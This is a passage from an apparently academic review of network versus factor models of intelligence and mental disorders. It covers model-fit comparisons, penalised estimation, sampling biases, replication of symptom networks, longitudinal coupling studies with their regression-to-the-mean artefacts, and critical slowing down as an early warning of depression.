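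Kan and colleagues checked for this problem by simulating 1,000 samples from each model. When the *g* model had produced the data, the BIC selected it 99.8% of the time and the AIC 86.7%. Neither selected the network in any sample, even when the search procedure generated a new network for each one. The network's success is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the simulated data came from a *g* model that was exactly right, whereas factor models of real data are only approximations. Two subtests may share some narrow skill that the four factors don't cover. The search procedure can give such a pair its own edge, but the factor models had no way to allow for it. If the unique parts of two subtests correlate at 0.2, leaving this out can raise χ² by up to about 73 in a sample of 1,800. A dozen or so such pairs could account for the whole gap of 793 between the *g* model and the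 network. A network can therefore fit better because the factor model is incomplete, even if *g* is real. Simulations based on the observed correlations, which neither factor model reproduces exactly, are consistent with this interpretation. In those simulations, the BIC never selected a factor model and always selected the network over one with all 105 edges.

Testing the chosen edges on new people is fairer, and Kan and colleagues did so with two other data sets. The first contained nine tests taken by 301 American schoolchildren in the 1930s. The researchers split the children at random, used one half to select 16 of the 36 possible edges, and fitted a network with those edges to the other half. The second contained seven short tests that 3,779 adults took by telephone. The researchers used people aged 35 to 54 to select the edges and fitted the network to two older groups. The network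 fitted better than the factor model in both data sets, although the strengths of the edges differed between the age groups.

We can learn little about *g* from either of these fairer comparisons. The model for the schoolchildren's tests had three narrower factors, and a *g* with three loadings can reproduce any ordinary set of positive correlations among three factors, so adding *g* made no difference to the fit. The factor model for the telephone tests had two correlated factors and no *g*. The networks did better than these groupings of tests into factors, which is a less interesting result than doing better than *g*.

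Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, fitted a factor model and a network model to the WAIS scores of 1,112 Hungarians aged 12 to 90. The factor model had *g* above five narrower factors. They estimated the network with the LASSO, which sets weak edges to zero, and 72 of the 105 possible edges remained.

| Data | People | Factor model | RMSEA, factor model | RMSEA, network | Numbers estimated (factor model, network) |
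|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American WAIS-IV | 1,800 | *g* above four factors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 34, 64 |
| School tests, second half | 151 | *g* above three factors | 0.12 | 0.08 | 21, 25 |
| Telephone tests, age 55–64 | 1,000 | two factors | 0.09 | 0.03 | 15, 21 |
| Telephone tests, age 65 and over | 903 | two factors | 0.13 | 0.04 | 15, 21 |
| Hungarian WAIS-IV | 1,112 | *g* above five factors | 0.06 | 0.02 | 35, 87 |

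Schmank and colleagues warned readers not to compare the two models directly, because they had fixed the factor model in advance and let the data shape the network. They nevertheless counted the factor model's imperfect fit as evidence against *g*. The warning was justified, because the ranking of the models depends on the version of the BIC. Lower scores are better, and the version they reported gives 384 for the network and 524 for the *g* model. In a sample of this size, that version adds a penalty of only 3.8 for each parameter a model estimates, while the ordinary BIC adds 7.0. Recalculating the ordinary BIC from their figures gives 661 for the network and 635 for the *g* model.

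### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should either specify both models in advance or give both the same freedom to adapt to the data. If the network can have an edge wherever the data suggest one, the factor model should be allowed extra correlations between pairs of tests. They should then compare the models on data from new people. A network derived from theory would be better still, but Kan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one.

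The comparison should also include the best factor models. In a bifactor model, *g* affects every test directly instead of acting through the narrower factors, as it does in a higher-order model. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, compared the two 166 times using data from 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of the comparisons. Kan and colleagues left the bifactor model out because they consider it unsatisfactory as an explanation. They may be right, but the model their network beat was the higher-order one, which usually loses to the bifactor model too. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* lists three possible explanations for the bifactor model's success: it is roughly true, the measures of fit are biased towards it, or a network produced the data.

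The psychologist Dennis McFarland made a different objection in *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices* (2020). The paper reported that networks fitted tables of partial correlations better than factor models did, but that the reverse was true for ordinary correlations. McFarland concluded that researchers should use ordinary correlations, because partial correlations leave out most of what the tests share.

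The objection does not seem to apply to the earlier studies, because researchers can recover the ordinary correlations from a network's edges and compare them with the observed ones. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021) replied in *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* that all their analyses had used ordinary correlations. Kan, De Jonge and colleagues (2020) added in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* that the standard software McFarland had used was unsuitable for the comparison. With different software, they again found support for networks, and this result replicated across the samples used to standardize the test.

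In their 2021 reply, Schmank and colleagues also reanalysed American WAIS-IV scores that McFarland had supplied, from 400 people aged 16 to 19, 1,000 aged 20 to 54 and 400 aged 55 to 69. The networks fitted almost perfectly, but the factor models were also adequate by looser standards, with an RMSEA of 0.07. The researchers concluded that psychologists should choose the model compatible with their theory of intelligence. That is sensible for working out a theory's consequences, but if the theory determines the choice of model, the model's fit can't also be evidence for the theory.

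Even if network models did better in a fair comparison, that would not distinguish mutualism from other explanations. Kan and colleagues interpret their results as support for mutualism, while Schmank and colleagues interpret very similar results as support for process overlap theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. An edge between two tests is compatible with both theories and with some shared causes. Kan and colleagues do not rule out common genetic or educational influences.

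*Comparing factor and network models of cognitive abilities using twin data* (Knyspel and Plomin, 2024) uses twins to make a more detailed comparison. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so researchers can estimate how much of the correlation between two abilities comes from genes and then look for a factor or a network in the genetic part alone. However, a genetic correlation has the same ambiguity as an ordinary one, because a gene could affect both abilities through a common cause or affect one ability that then helps the other.

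### The strength of *g* at different ages

Mutualism predicts that *g* should be weaker in young children than in adults, because the correlations take time to develop. This prediction can be tested without comparing model fit. Gignac (2014) tested it in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* with 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90.

Gignac measured the strength of *g* with omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. This share rose only slightly between the ages of 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given to each age group.

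The number of subtests matters because their unique parts partly cancel out in a total score. If $k$ tests all have a loading of $\lambda$ on a single factor, then

$$\omega_h = \frac{k\lambda^2}{k\lambda^2 + 1 - \lambda^2}$$

With loadings of 0.7, this gives 0.85 for six tests and 0.92 for twelve, although *g* is equally strong in both cases. The average loading does not rise just because there are more tests, and it gave little evidence that *g* strengthens with age.

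Gignac concluded that the study had failed to confirm mutualism, but stressed that it had important limitations and offered an alternative explanation. People of different ages took different sets of subtests, so a change in *g* is hard to separate from a change in the tests. Abilities could also have become correlated before the age of 2.5.

The result is still a problem for the simplest version of mutualism, in which *g* can emerge early and stay stable only if the final correlations are far too high.

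### How penalised estimation produces sparse networks

Networks of symptoms have a further complication, which is that the usual method of estimation favours networks with few edges. Twenty symptoms have 190 possible edges, and many studies have only a few hundred participants. Without some restriction, random error would fill the network with spurious edges. The LASSO deals with this by choosing the edges, $\omega_{ij}$, that maximise

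$$\text{log-likelihood} - \rho\sum_{i<j}|\omega_{ij}|$$

The first term measures how well the network predicts the data. The second penalizes the total strength of the edges, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.

In the simplest case, with one edge, the LASSO moves the ordinary estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.08, an estimate of 0.17 becomes 0.09 and an estimate of 0.06 becomes 0.

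In the earlier example of 16 tests with a single common factor, every true edge was about 0.06. In a sample of 500 people, random error would put some estimates above 0.08 and others below it. Applying the simple rule to each edge separately would keep only about a third of the 120 edges, and their estimated strengths would differ. A researcher might conclude that a few specific abilities affect one another, even though the data came from a single common cause.

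Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman (2016), in *Estimating Psychopathological Networks*, showed this with simulated data. They used a network in which every pair of symptoms had an edge of 0.2, which is equivalent to a model with one trait and interchangeable symptoms. In samples of up to 1,000 people, the LASSO returned a sparse network with edges of varying strength. Estimates without a penalty were worse and included many negative edges. But when the true network was sparse, the LASSO recovered it very well.

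They then simulated a more realistic case, in which two disorders caused all the symptoms. These were generalized anxiety and dysthymia, a long-lasting form of depression, and they correlated at 0.55. Four symptoms, such as insomnia, appeared under both disorders, and the two versions of each were made to correlate more strongly than the disorders alone would cause. With 10 million simulated people, the estimated network was dense, and an edge linked the two versions of each shared symptom. With 1,000 people, the LASSO removed many of the edges and kept only two of those four links. In the simulation, the disorders themselves were correlated and no symptom affected any other, but someone who saw only this smaller sample's network might think that a few bridge symptoms explained why the disorders occur together.

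Researchers can instead assume that a few traits explain all the edges, which almost always gives a dense network. When Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman did this with data from a sparse network, they found many edges that did not exist. Neither method can test its own assumption, but comparing how well different penalties predict can help. In the two-disorder simulation, a method that could either remove weak edges or only shrink them ended up shrinking them. The choice of method also mattered less with 5,000 people.

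A missing edge is hard to interpret. As Marsman and Rhemtulla explain in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, an estimate of zero from the LASSO could mean either that the data show no link or that there were too few data to find one.

### Samples of patients

The choice of participants can also distort a network. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms. Suppose that the nine symptoms are unrelated and each occurs in half the population. Among people with at least five, any two symptoms will correlate at −0.08, because someone who lacks one symptom must have more of the others to qualify. The network's edges, which are partial correlations with all the other symptoms held fixed, will be stronger, at −0.19.

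This effect, called Berkson's bias, can also hide real links. Suppose instead that the nine symptoms form an Ising network in which every edge is 0.1 and each symptom still occurs in half the population. Any two symptoms then correlate at 0.23. Among people with at least five symptoms, the correlation is almost zero, so a study of patients would find no network even though every symptom affected every other.

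This matters because the network theory predicts that people vulnerable to a disorder have more strongly connected symptoms. Haslbeck and Fried (2017), in *How predictable are symptoms in psychopathological networks?*, reanalysed 25 data sets from 18 papers and measured how well each symptom could be predicted from the others. Symptoms tended to be less predictable in clinical samples than in healthy ones. The rank correlation between a sample's severity and its average predictability was −0.81. Haslbeck and Fried consider this result preliminary, partly because many samples were hard to classify. The result seems to be evidence against the theory, but selecting patients by their symptoms could produce the same pattern.

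Questionnaires can create edges too. Some interviews skip the remaining questions about depression if a person reports no low mood, and researchers may record the skipped symptoms as absent. These symptoms then correlate because they are all marked absent in the same people. Haslbeck and Fried suspect that this explains the unusually high predictability in one well-known network of depression and anxiety, based on 9,282 people.

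### Whether the edges replicate

The network researcher Eiko Fried warned in a blog post, *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks*, that the field could face a replicability crisis like the one in the rest of psychology. In 2017, Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger argued that symptom networks did replicate poorly. They compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms from two large surveys, one American and one Australian. They mainly measured details, such as which edges appeared in only one of the networks and whether the same symptoms ranked as most central.

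Borsboom and colleagues reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. They compared the networks as wholes, mainly by correlating each edge's strength in one network with its strength in the other, and found close agreement. In 2019, Forbes and colleagues again found that many individual edges differed between networks. Network researchers replied that year that Forbes and colleagues had compared only the best estimate of each edge and had dismissed two statistical tests that indicated better replicability.

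Both sides could be right about what they measured. Suppose that the true edge strengths have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the random error in each study has a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimated strengths will then agree closely across two studies, with a correlation of about 0.92. But if both studies drop edges with estimated strengths below 0.06, an edge with a true strength of exactly 0.06 has an even chance of appearing in each, so half the time it will appear in only one of them.

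The correlation between whole networks is enough to show that the general pattern of associations is stable. But claims about bridge symptoms or the best symptom to treat depend on particular edges, so the measures that Forbes and colleagues used are more relevant to them.

*Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (Huth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on individual edges. It reanalysed 293 networks from 126 published papers and calculated a Bayes factor for each edge, which compares how well the data fit networks with and without that edge. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if the edge exists, and one of 1/10 means they are ten times as probable if it does not.

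- About a third of the edges had inconclusive evidence, with a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3.
- About half had weak evidence, beyond those limits but not beyond 1/10 or 10.
- Fewer than a fifth had strong evidence, with a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10.

For four-fifths of the edges, the original studies had too little data to be confident about whether the edge exists, but this does not mean that those edges are wrong. Larger samples gave clearer results. In an earlier version of the paper, which counted 294 networks, studies with more than 70 people per possible edge had sufficient evidence for over half of their edges. A network of 20 symptoms would need more than 13,300 people to meet that standard. Among the intelligence studies above, the American WAIS-IV data had about 17 people per possible edge and the Hungarian data about 11.

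Some edges can be clear even when the whole network is not. *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* reanalysed a well-known network of 17 post-traumatic stress symptoms. The original study had 362 participants, fewer than three per possible edge. Marsman and colleagues were very uncertain about the network's overall structure but could be confident about some parts of it.

### Central symptoms and treatment

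Many network studies rank symptoms by centrality, often by adding up the strengths of each symptom's edges. Some researchers have suggested that clinicians treat the most central symptom first, because the benefits should spread to the others.

The ranking can be an accident of sampling. Fried gives the example of a network of eight symptoms in which every edge is equally strong, so all eight are equally central. In any real sample, random error will make the estimated edges unequal, and one symptom will appear to be the most central.

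Centrality is also only a relative measure. The most central symptom in a weak network may be only weakly connected to the other symptoms. Haslbeck and Fried found that the other symptoms could explain from 10% to 50% of the variance in symptoms with a centrality of 0.5. Two other common measures of centrality, which depend on the shortest paths through the network, had almost no relation to the share of variance explained.

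A symptom may be central because the questionnaire includes it twice. In a network from a study of bereaved and married older adults, the most predictable symptoms included feeling sad, lonely and depressed. Haslbeck and Fried point out that these feelings may affect one another strongly, or that "sad" and "depressed" may be two words for the same emotion. If they are the same emotion, treating one to relieve the other would make little sense.

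Symptom networks might still help clinicians predict who will benefit from treatment. *A data re-analysis confirms the value of symptom networks* (Schumacher, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) reports support for using them to predict the outcome of psychotherapy. But predicting a patient's recovery well doesn't show which symptom to treat.

The edges have no direction, so they cannot show this either. Suppose that a survey finds edges between insomnia and fatigue and between fatigue and poor concentration, but none between insomnia and poor concentration. Fatigue is the most central symptom. Three causal arrangements would produce exactly this network:

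| Causal arrangement | Symptoms that improve if treatment relieves only fatigue |
|---|---|
| Insomnia causes fatigue, which causes poor concentration | Poor concentration |
| Poor concentration causes fatigue, which causes insomnia | Insomnia |
| Fatigue causes both insomnia and poor concentration | Both |

The survey can provide evidence against a fourth arrangement, in which insomnia and poor concentration independently cause fatigue, because those two symptoms would then be uncorrelated. Adding more participants would not show which of the other three arrangements is correct.

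## Evidence from repeated measurements

Mutualism is a theory of growth, so it makes predictions about people who take the same tests more than once. If vocabulary helps reasoning develop, then of two children who reason equally well today, the one with the larger vocabulary should improve more at reasoning over the next year. Psychologists call the effect of one variable's level on the later change in another a coupling.

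### The latent change score model

Most studies of coupling use a latent change score model. For two abilities, $x$ and $y$, measured at times 1 and 2, it is

$$x_2 - x_1 = c + \beta x_1 + \gamma y_1 + e$$

- $c$ is a constant, which sets the general amount of growth.
- $\beta$ is the self-feedback, the effect of the earlier level of $x$ on its own change.
- $\gamma$ is the coupling, the effect of the earlier level of $y$ on the change in $x$.
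- $e$ is the part of the change that neither level explains.

A matching equation describes the change in $y$. The change is called "latent" because the model treats it as a separate variable, but with one test per ability it is just the difference between two scores. Self-feedback is usually negative, possibly because people who start high are close to their ceiling or because their first score was partly luck. The coupling corresponds to an entry of the interaction matrix in the mutualism model.

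*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) used this model to compare three theories. In *g* theory, growth in general ability raises all the scores together, so both couplings should be zero. In the psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory, people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should speed up the growth of vocabulary, but vocabulary should not speed up the growth of reasoning. Mutualism predicts that both couplings are positive.

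### Vocabulary and reasoning

The participants were aged 14 to 25 and took two subtests of a standard intelligence test. In one they defined words, and in the other they completed visual patterns. A *Corrigendum* (2019) later fixed some scoring errors, and correcting them hardly changed the results. In the corrected data, 784 people took the tests and 563 of them retook them about 18 months later. Average scores rose by only about 0.6 points on each test, although people differed in how much they changed.

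Both couplings were positive. Among people with the same first reasoning score, those who scored ten points higher on the vocabulary test improved about half a point more in reasoning. The mutualism model had a χ² of 0.3, compared with 26.5 for the investment model and 29.0 for the *g* model, and had the best AIC and BIC.

The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence for the mutualism model than it looks. Two tests taken twice give four scores, which have ten variances and covariances. The model estimates ten numbers to describe these, so it can match any values. The only assumption the data could have contradicted is that age affects people's first scores but has no direct effect on how much they change.

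The way age was modelled also explains much of why the *g* model fit worse. In the main comparison, age could affect the test scores only through *g*. When Kievit and colleagues also let age affect the scores directly, the mutualism model's BIC advantage fell from 29 to 7. The evidence for mutualism therefore depends mostly on whether the couplings are above zero.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children, who took the same tests at about ages 6, 7 and 8. The mutualism model again fitted best. The 2017 paper had predicted that younger children would show stronger couplings and weaker self-feedback, because their abilities are changing faster. All the estimates differed in the predicted direction, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The table shows standardized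 effects, with two values for the children because their change was measured over two periods.

| Effect | Ages 14–25 | Ages 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary on change in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33, 0.45 |
| Reasoning on change in vocabulary | 0.16 | 0.22, 0.28 |
| Reasoning on its own change | −0.60 | −0.27, −0.39 |
| Vocabulary on its own change | −0.36 | −0.19, −0.23 |

A third data set covers the ages in between. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* followed children with and without language disorder from age 7 to 13 and measured reasoning with a different test, in which children arrange blocks. The couplings were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.28.

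### How noise can produce a coupling

The result is therefore easy to replicate, but a statistical artefact would be too. Suppose that two tests, each taken twice, measure a single ability that never changes. Half of the variance of each score comes from the ability and half from noise, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep, which differs for each test and occasion. Any two of the four scores then correlate at 0.5.

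The first scores on the two tests are equally good guides to the unchanging ability, so the best prediction of the second $x$ score uses them equally. With all scores expressed as distances from the average, it is

$$\hat{x}_2 = 0.33\,x_1 + 0.33\,y_1$$

Subtracting $x_1$ from both sides gives the predicted change:

$$\hat{x}_2 - x_1 = -0.67\,x_1 + 0.33\,y_1$$

The analysis finds a coupling of 0.33, although nobody's ability has changed and neither test score affects the other.

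Two people with average scores on $x$ show why. Anna scores one standard deviation above average on $y$, and Ben scores one below. Anna's ability is probably above average, so she was probably unlucky on $x$, and her $x$ score should rise by about 0.33 next time. Ben's should fall by the same amount. This is regression to the mean, but each person regresses towards their own level, which the other test helps to predict. The same calculation works with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, so the data appear to show both of the positive couplings that mutualism predicts. A larger sample would estimate these false couplings more precisely but would not remove them.

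Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, simulated groups of 10,000 people whose abilities did not change, and the model still regularly found couplings. More reliable tests did not solve the problem, because when nothing changes, the differences between first and second scores are entirely noise, however little noise there is. Measuring each ability with several items didn't help either if the noise on a given day affected all of them.

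They then reanalysed the 2017 data. When they removed the adjustment for people's first reasoning score, vocabulary had almost no relation to the change in reasoning. The numbers in the original model show how this happens. The direct coupling was 0.203, but people with large vocabularies also tended to start with high reasoning scores ($r$ = 0.374), and a high start went with less improvement (−0.602). The total is

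$$0.203 + 0.374 \times (-0.602) = -0.022$$

People with large vocabularies gained more in reasoning only when compared with people who had the same first reasoning score, and noise distorts that comparison.

Sorjonen and colleagues also ran the analysis backwards, predicting earlier reasoning scores from later ones. They expected the estimated effect to turn negative if the coupling was real, but it stayed positive, though small and not statistically significant. They describe their results as a criticism of this evidence, not a refutation of mutualism.

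### What the reanalysis can settle

Neither of these checks can rule out a real coupling. Suppose the tests in the example contain no noise and people's abilities really do change. Each year, a person's $x$ becomes a third of the old $x$, plus a third of the old $y$, plus some new influences, and $y$ changes in the same way. If the new influences on the two abilities correlate at 0.25, all four scores again correlate at 0.5. The coupling of 0.33 is now real, but the correlations are identical to those in the example with noise, so both checks give the same results as before. Removing the adjustment would still make the estimated coupling disappear, and running the analysis backwards would still leave it positive.

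With two waves of testing, real coupling and pure noise can be statistically equivalent, but a third wave can separate them. The first and third $x$ scores will still correlate at 0.5 if the ability never changes, but the correlation will fall to 0.33 if the abilities change by the rule above, because each year's new influences make people's later scores less like their first ones.

The strongest published criticism of the 2023 simulation comes from a separate dispute over whether pupils' confidence in their abilities improves their marks. Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *On Model Interpretability and Time-Reversal Testing in Analyses of Reciprocal Effects*, object that the simulated scores included no development, so they cannot show how the model behaves when people develop. This is correct, but a method for detecting coupling should not find it when no one is developing.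 The simulation shows that the artefact can occur. Whether it explains the 2017 results depends on how much of the change in those scores was noise.

Núñez-Regueiro and colleagues also argue that their opponents reversed time for only one of the two variables. When Núñez-Regueiro's team reversed both in the data on pupils' confidence, the effect did change sign. The reversal was also incomplete in the 2023 reanalysis of vocabulary and reasoning, which used the first vocabulary scores in both the forward and the time-reversed analyses. But as the example shows, a real coupling may keep the same sign even when time is reversed for both variables.

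A simulation in the 2019 study partly addresses the objection. Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in which a growing *g* was the only source of development, and the *g* model beat the mutualism model in 999 of them, so the artefact is unlikely to make mutualism win if a single *g* really is responsible for the scores. However, the simulation did not include two separate, stable abilities that correlate for reasons dating from before the study, and noise would create positive couplings between those as well. The researchers also corrected for measurement error using the test manual's figures for consistency between items, but those figures don't capture the effect of a bad day, which lowers the scores on all the items together.

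Their growth-curve analysis is more convincing. It fits a line through each child's three scores on each test, then tests whether the starting level on one test predicts the slope on the other, without adjusting for the starting level on that second test. Children who started with larger vocabularies improved faster at reasoning (0.43), and those who started as better reasoners improved faster at vocabulary (0.51). Sorjonen and colleagues agree that regression to the mean should affect this result less.

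A common cause could still explain this result if children with high general ability both start ahead and learn everything faster. A high starting vocabulary should then also predict faster vocabulary growth, but adding such effects to the model did not improve it. This is some evidence against a common cause, although a ceiling on the test could hide the effect.

### Separating stable differences from change

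Newer studies try to remove lasting differences between people before they look for couplings. The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which needs at least three waves, splits each score into three parts:

$$x_{it} = \mu_t + s_i + d_{it}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of everyone at time $t$, $s_i$ is how far person $i$ usually is from that average, and $d_{it}$ is how far the person is from their own usual level at time $t$. Fitting the model then tests whether a child who is better at $y$ this year than is usual for that child will also be better than usual at $x$ next year. In the example with noise, $s_i$ would absorb the unchanging ability and the remaining deviations would be unrelated, so the estimated coupling would correctly be zero. In 2019, Kievit and colleagues fitted such a model to the children's scores and again found positive effects in both directions.

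This approach does not remove temporary common causes, such as a good teacher who improves both abilities for a year. It may also remove too much, since under mutualism the lasting differences between people result partly from earlier coupling. A study that found no effect would show only that abilities were not affecting one another during the years it covered.

Ren and three colleagues used the model with 160 Chinese schoolchildren, whom they tested every year from fourth to sixth grade. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence*. The children learned chains that linked abstract shapes to letters and to other shapes, and took two reasoning tests. Those who did better than usual at learning the chains tended to do better than expected at reasoning a year later, and the reverse was also true. The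 effects remained after the researchers allowed for working memory and processing speed at the start of the study.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, challenged this conclusion. They did not have the original data, so they simulated scores with the same sample size and correlations. That is enough to reproduce the main estimates, because these models depend only on the correlations. They fitted five models, all of which matched the data well:

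| Model | Learning and later reasoning | Reasoning and later learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as in the original study | positive (0.29) | not clearly above zero (0.13) |
| Two models with time reversed | apparent reduction | apparent reduction |
| Latent change score model | no effect (−0.01) | no effect (−0.05) |
| Stable traits plus shared temporary influences | no direct effect in the model | no direct effect in the model |

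The disagreement among the first four models is weaker evidence than it seems. The earlier example showed that reversing time is not a reliable test. The latent change score model in this comparison had no self-feedback, so it tests whether good learners improved more at reasoning overall, not whether they improved more than children who started at the same level.

The last model is a greater problem for Ren and colleagues. It assumes that neither ability affects the other, and that both depend on stable traits and on influences that come and go, such as a child's health or motivation that year. Calculated from the reported fit, its AIC is about 12 points better than that of the original type of model, because it describes the correlations almost as well with ten fewer parameters. The data therefore give no reason to think the abilities interact, although with a sample of 160 children they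 do not rule it out.

*Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (Fiedler, Barton and Kipman, 2025) used data from 1,726 children in German primary schools who took annual tests starting in first grade. Cognitive ability predicted later mathematics scores with small to moderate effects. The effects of mathematics on later ability were all below 0.20, the smallest size the researchers considered practically relevant. They concluded that the influence runs mainly from ability to mathematics.

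This result is open to doubt for several reasons. Adding the effects of mathematics on ability significantly improved the model's fit, so whether they count as absent depends on the cut-off. Only 366 children had complete data for all four years. The researchers used an ordinary cross-lagged model, which predicts each year's score from the previous year's scores on both tests without separating out stable differences between children. Subtracting the previous year's score from both sides of the model's equation gives the latent change score equation, so the objection about noise applies here too.

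Noise could even explain the direction of the result. Each grade took a different mathematics test, and mathematics scores were less stable from year to year than ability scores. When a child's last mathematics score predicts the next one poorly, the model gives more weight to the ability score, so ability appears to affect mathematics more than mathematics affects ability.

*How early reading, mathematics, and cognitive skills mutually support each other* followed 205 Dutch children through five waves of tests, from kindergarten to second grade. The tests covered ten skills, including vocabulary, working memory and rapid naming (naming a series of familiar items as quickly as possible). Children who started with better rapid naming and a better grasp of the sounds in words improved faster in both reading and arithmetic.

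Growth rates in different skills also tended to correlate positively, a pattern the paper calls a "developmental manifold". Both mutualism and *g* theory predict this. Early arithmetic predicted reading fluency in second grade, even after allowing for earlier reading, but only earlier arithmetic predicted later arithmetic. Mutualism can accommodate one-way effects like these, but it did not predict which ones would appear.

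### Common causes and coupling in mental disorders

Researchers have applied the same methods to psychiatric symptoms. Psychiatric disorders often occur together, so a single factor summarizes much of the variation in symptoms between people. Psychologists call it the *p* factor, by analogy with *g*, and disagree about whether it causes the symptoms. In *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism*, Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues (2023) compared the two explanations in two large groups, using analyses mostly specified in advance.

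The first group was 1,482 young people in Zurich who answered 42 questions at about ages 13, 15, 17 and 20. The questions covered anxiety and depression, aggression, attention problems, and a lack of helpful behaviour towards others. In the common-cause model, change in the *p* factor drove change in all four areas. In the mutualism model, a person's level in each area could affect later change in the others.

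The mutualism model fitted better on every measure of fit, with a BIC of 503,217 compared with 506,890. But mutualism predicts positive couplings, and 15 of the 36 estimates were negative. Only five estimates were statistically significant, and two of those were negative. Measurement noise would tend to push the estimates upwards, which makes these results especially striking.

The model may have outperformed the common-cause model for reasons other than its main mechanism, the couplings, which had little effect. It had 119 more adjustable parameters, only 36 of which were couplings, and some of the others allowed changes in the four areas to correlate for unexplained reasons. The common-cause model may have done worse because anxiety, aggression and attention problems do not rise and fall together as closely as a single *p* factor requires. That would be evidence against one dominant cause,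 but it would not show that the problems cause one another.

The second group contained 6,443 people from a European study of ageing, with an average age of about 61 at the start. In five waves, mostly two years apart, they reported which of 12 symptoms of depression they had. Aristodemou and colleagues combined the symptoms into two scores, one for emotional suffering and one for loss of motivation. The mutualism model did better on the AIC and BIC, but the common-cause model did better on the RMSEA. Six of the eight couplings were positive, but only two were statistically significant, and the larger of these was 0.11. Removing the unexplained correlations between changes in the mutualism model raised its χ² by 3,420, so unmeasured influences were probably important.

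These results are evidence against the idea that broad areas of mental health affect one another over periods of years. They are weaker evidence against the network theory of mental disorders, which is about individual symptoms and often about much shorter periods. As Aristodemou and colleagues point out, a sleepless night can cause fatigue the next day, but a survey repeated after a year or more will not detect that effect. They also warn that this defence can be used to explain away almost any negative result if the theory does not specify how quickly symptoms affect one another.

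### Daily records of symptoms

Some studies ask people to rate their mood and symptoms several times a day on a phone, often for weeks. With enough ratings, researchers can estimate a separate network for each person:

$$x_{i,t} = c_i + \sum_j \phi_{ij}\,x_{j,t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

The number $\phi_{ij}$ measures how well symptom $j$ at one rating predicts symptom $i$ at the next, with the other earlier ratings held fixed. Unlike the edges in a network from a single survey, the links these numbers describe have a direction, and differences between people cannot create them.

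Measurement error can still make one symptom appear to affect another. Suppose that a low mood lasts all day and affects a person's ratings of both sadness and tiredness, and that each rating also contains some random error. As with the two tests in the earlier example, sadness at noon will then help predict tiredness in the afternoon, even if neither affects the other. The interval between ratings also matters. If worry disturbs concentration within minutes, ratings taken three hours apart may show worry and concentration problems rising together, but not which came first.

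Daily records can also test a more distinctive prediction of the network theory. If depression is a self-sustaining state, a person close to tipping into it should recover more and more slowly from small upsets. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and Cramer and colleagues saw a sign of it in their simulation of depression.

The small network with strong links from the discussion of self-sustaining states shows why. Let the share of active symptoms at each step depend on the share at the step before:

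$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(8p_t-4+s)}}$$

When something slightly disturbs the network at rest, each step multiplies the disturbance by the slope of this curve, $8p(1-p)$. If small random disturbances keep occurring, the slope is also the correlation between one state and the next.

| Stress ($s$) | Share of symptoms active at rest | Correlation between successive states | Steps until a disturbance falls below a tenth |
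|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.17 | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.71 | 7 |
| 1.05 | 12% | 0.86 | 15 |

As stress rises from zero to 1.05, the number of active symptoms increases only slightly, but recovery from disturbances becomes several times slower. At the tipping point, a stress of about 1.07, disturbances stop fading. A clinician who tracked how quickly a patient recovered from disturbances might therefore see a relapse coming before the number of active symptoms rose much.

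*Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression* (van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues, 2014) found that people whose emotions carried over more from one rating to the next were more likely to have a later shift in depression. But the study compared different people, and some people's moods may always be slow to change. *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (Wichers and Groot, 2016) followed one man for 239 days while he gradually reduced his antidepressants. His successive ratings became more alike before his symptoms returned, as the theory predicts. In later studies with more patients, this signal has appeared before some relapses but not others, and also in some people who did not relapse.

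Judging by the model, the signal might be unreliable. A sudden shock, such as a bereavement, could push a person past the tipping point without any period of slow recovery. False alarms are also possible. In a network with the same threshold but links of strength 3, which has no tipping point, the correlation between successive states still rises from about 0.06 without stress to 0.75 when stress reaches 2.5. Slow recovery therefore doesn't show that a jump is near, or even that one is possible.

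A moderate increase in a correlation would also be hard to detect with 30 ratings, because random error in a correlation of 0.17 has a standard deviation of about 0.18. More ratings make the estimate more precise, but collecting them takes longer, and the person's condition may change in the meantime.

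## Evidence from training, treatment, brain damage and genes

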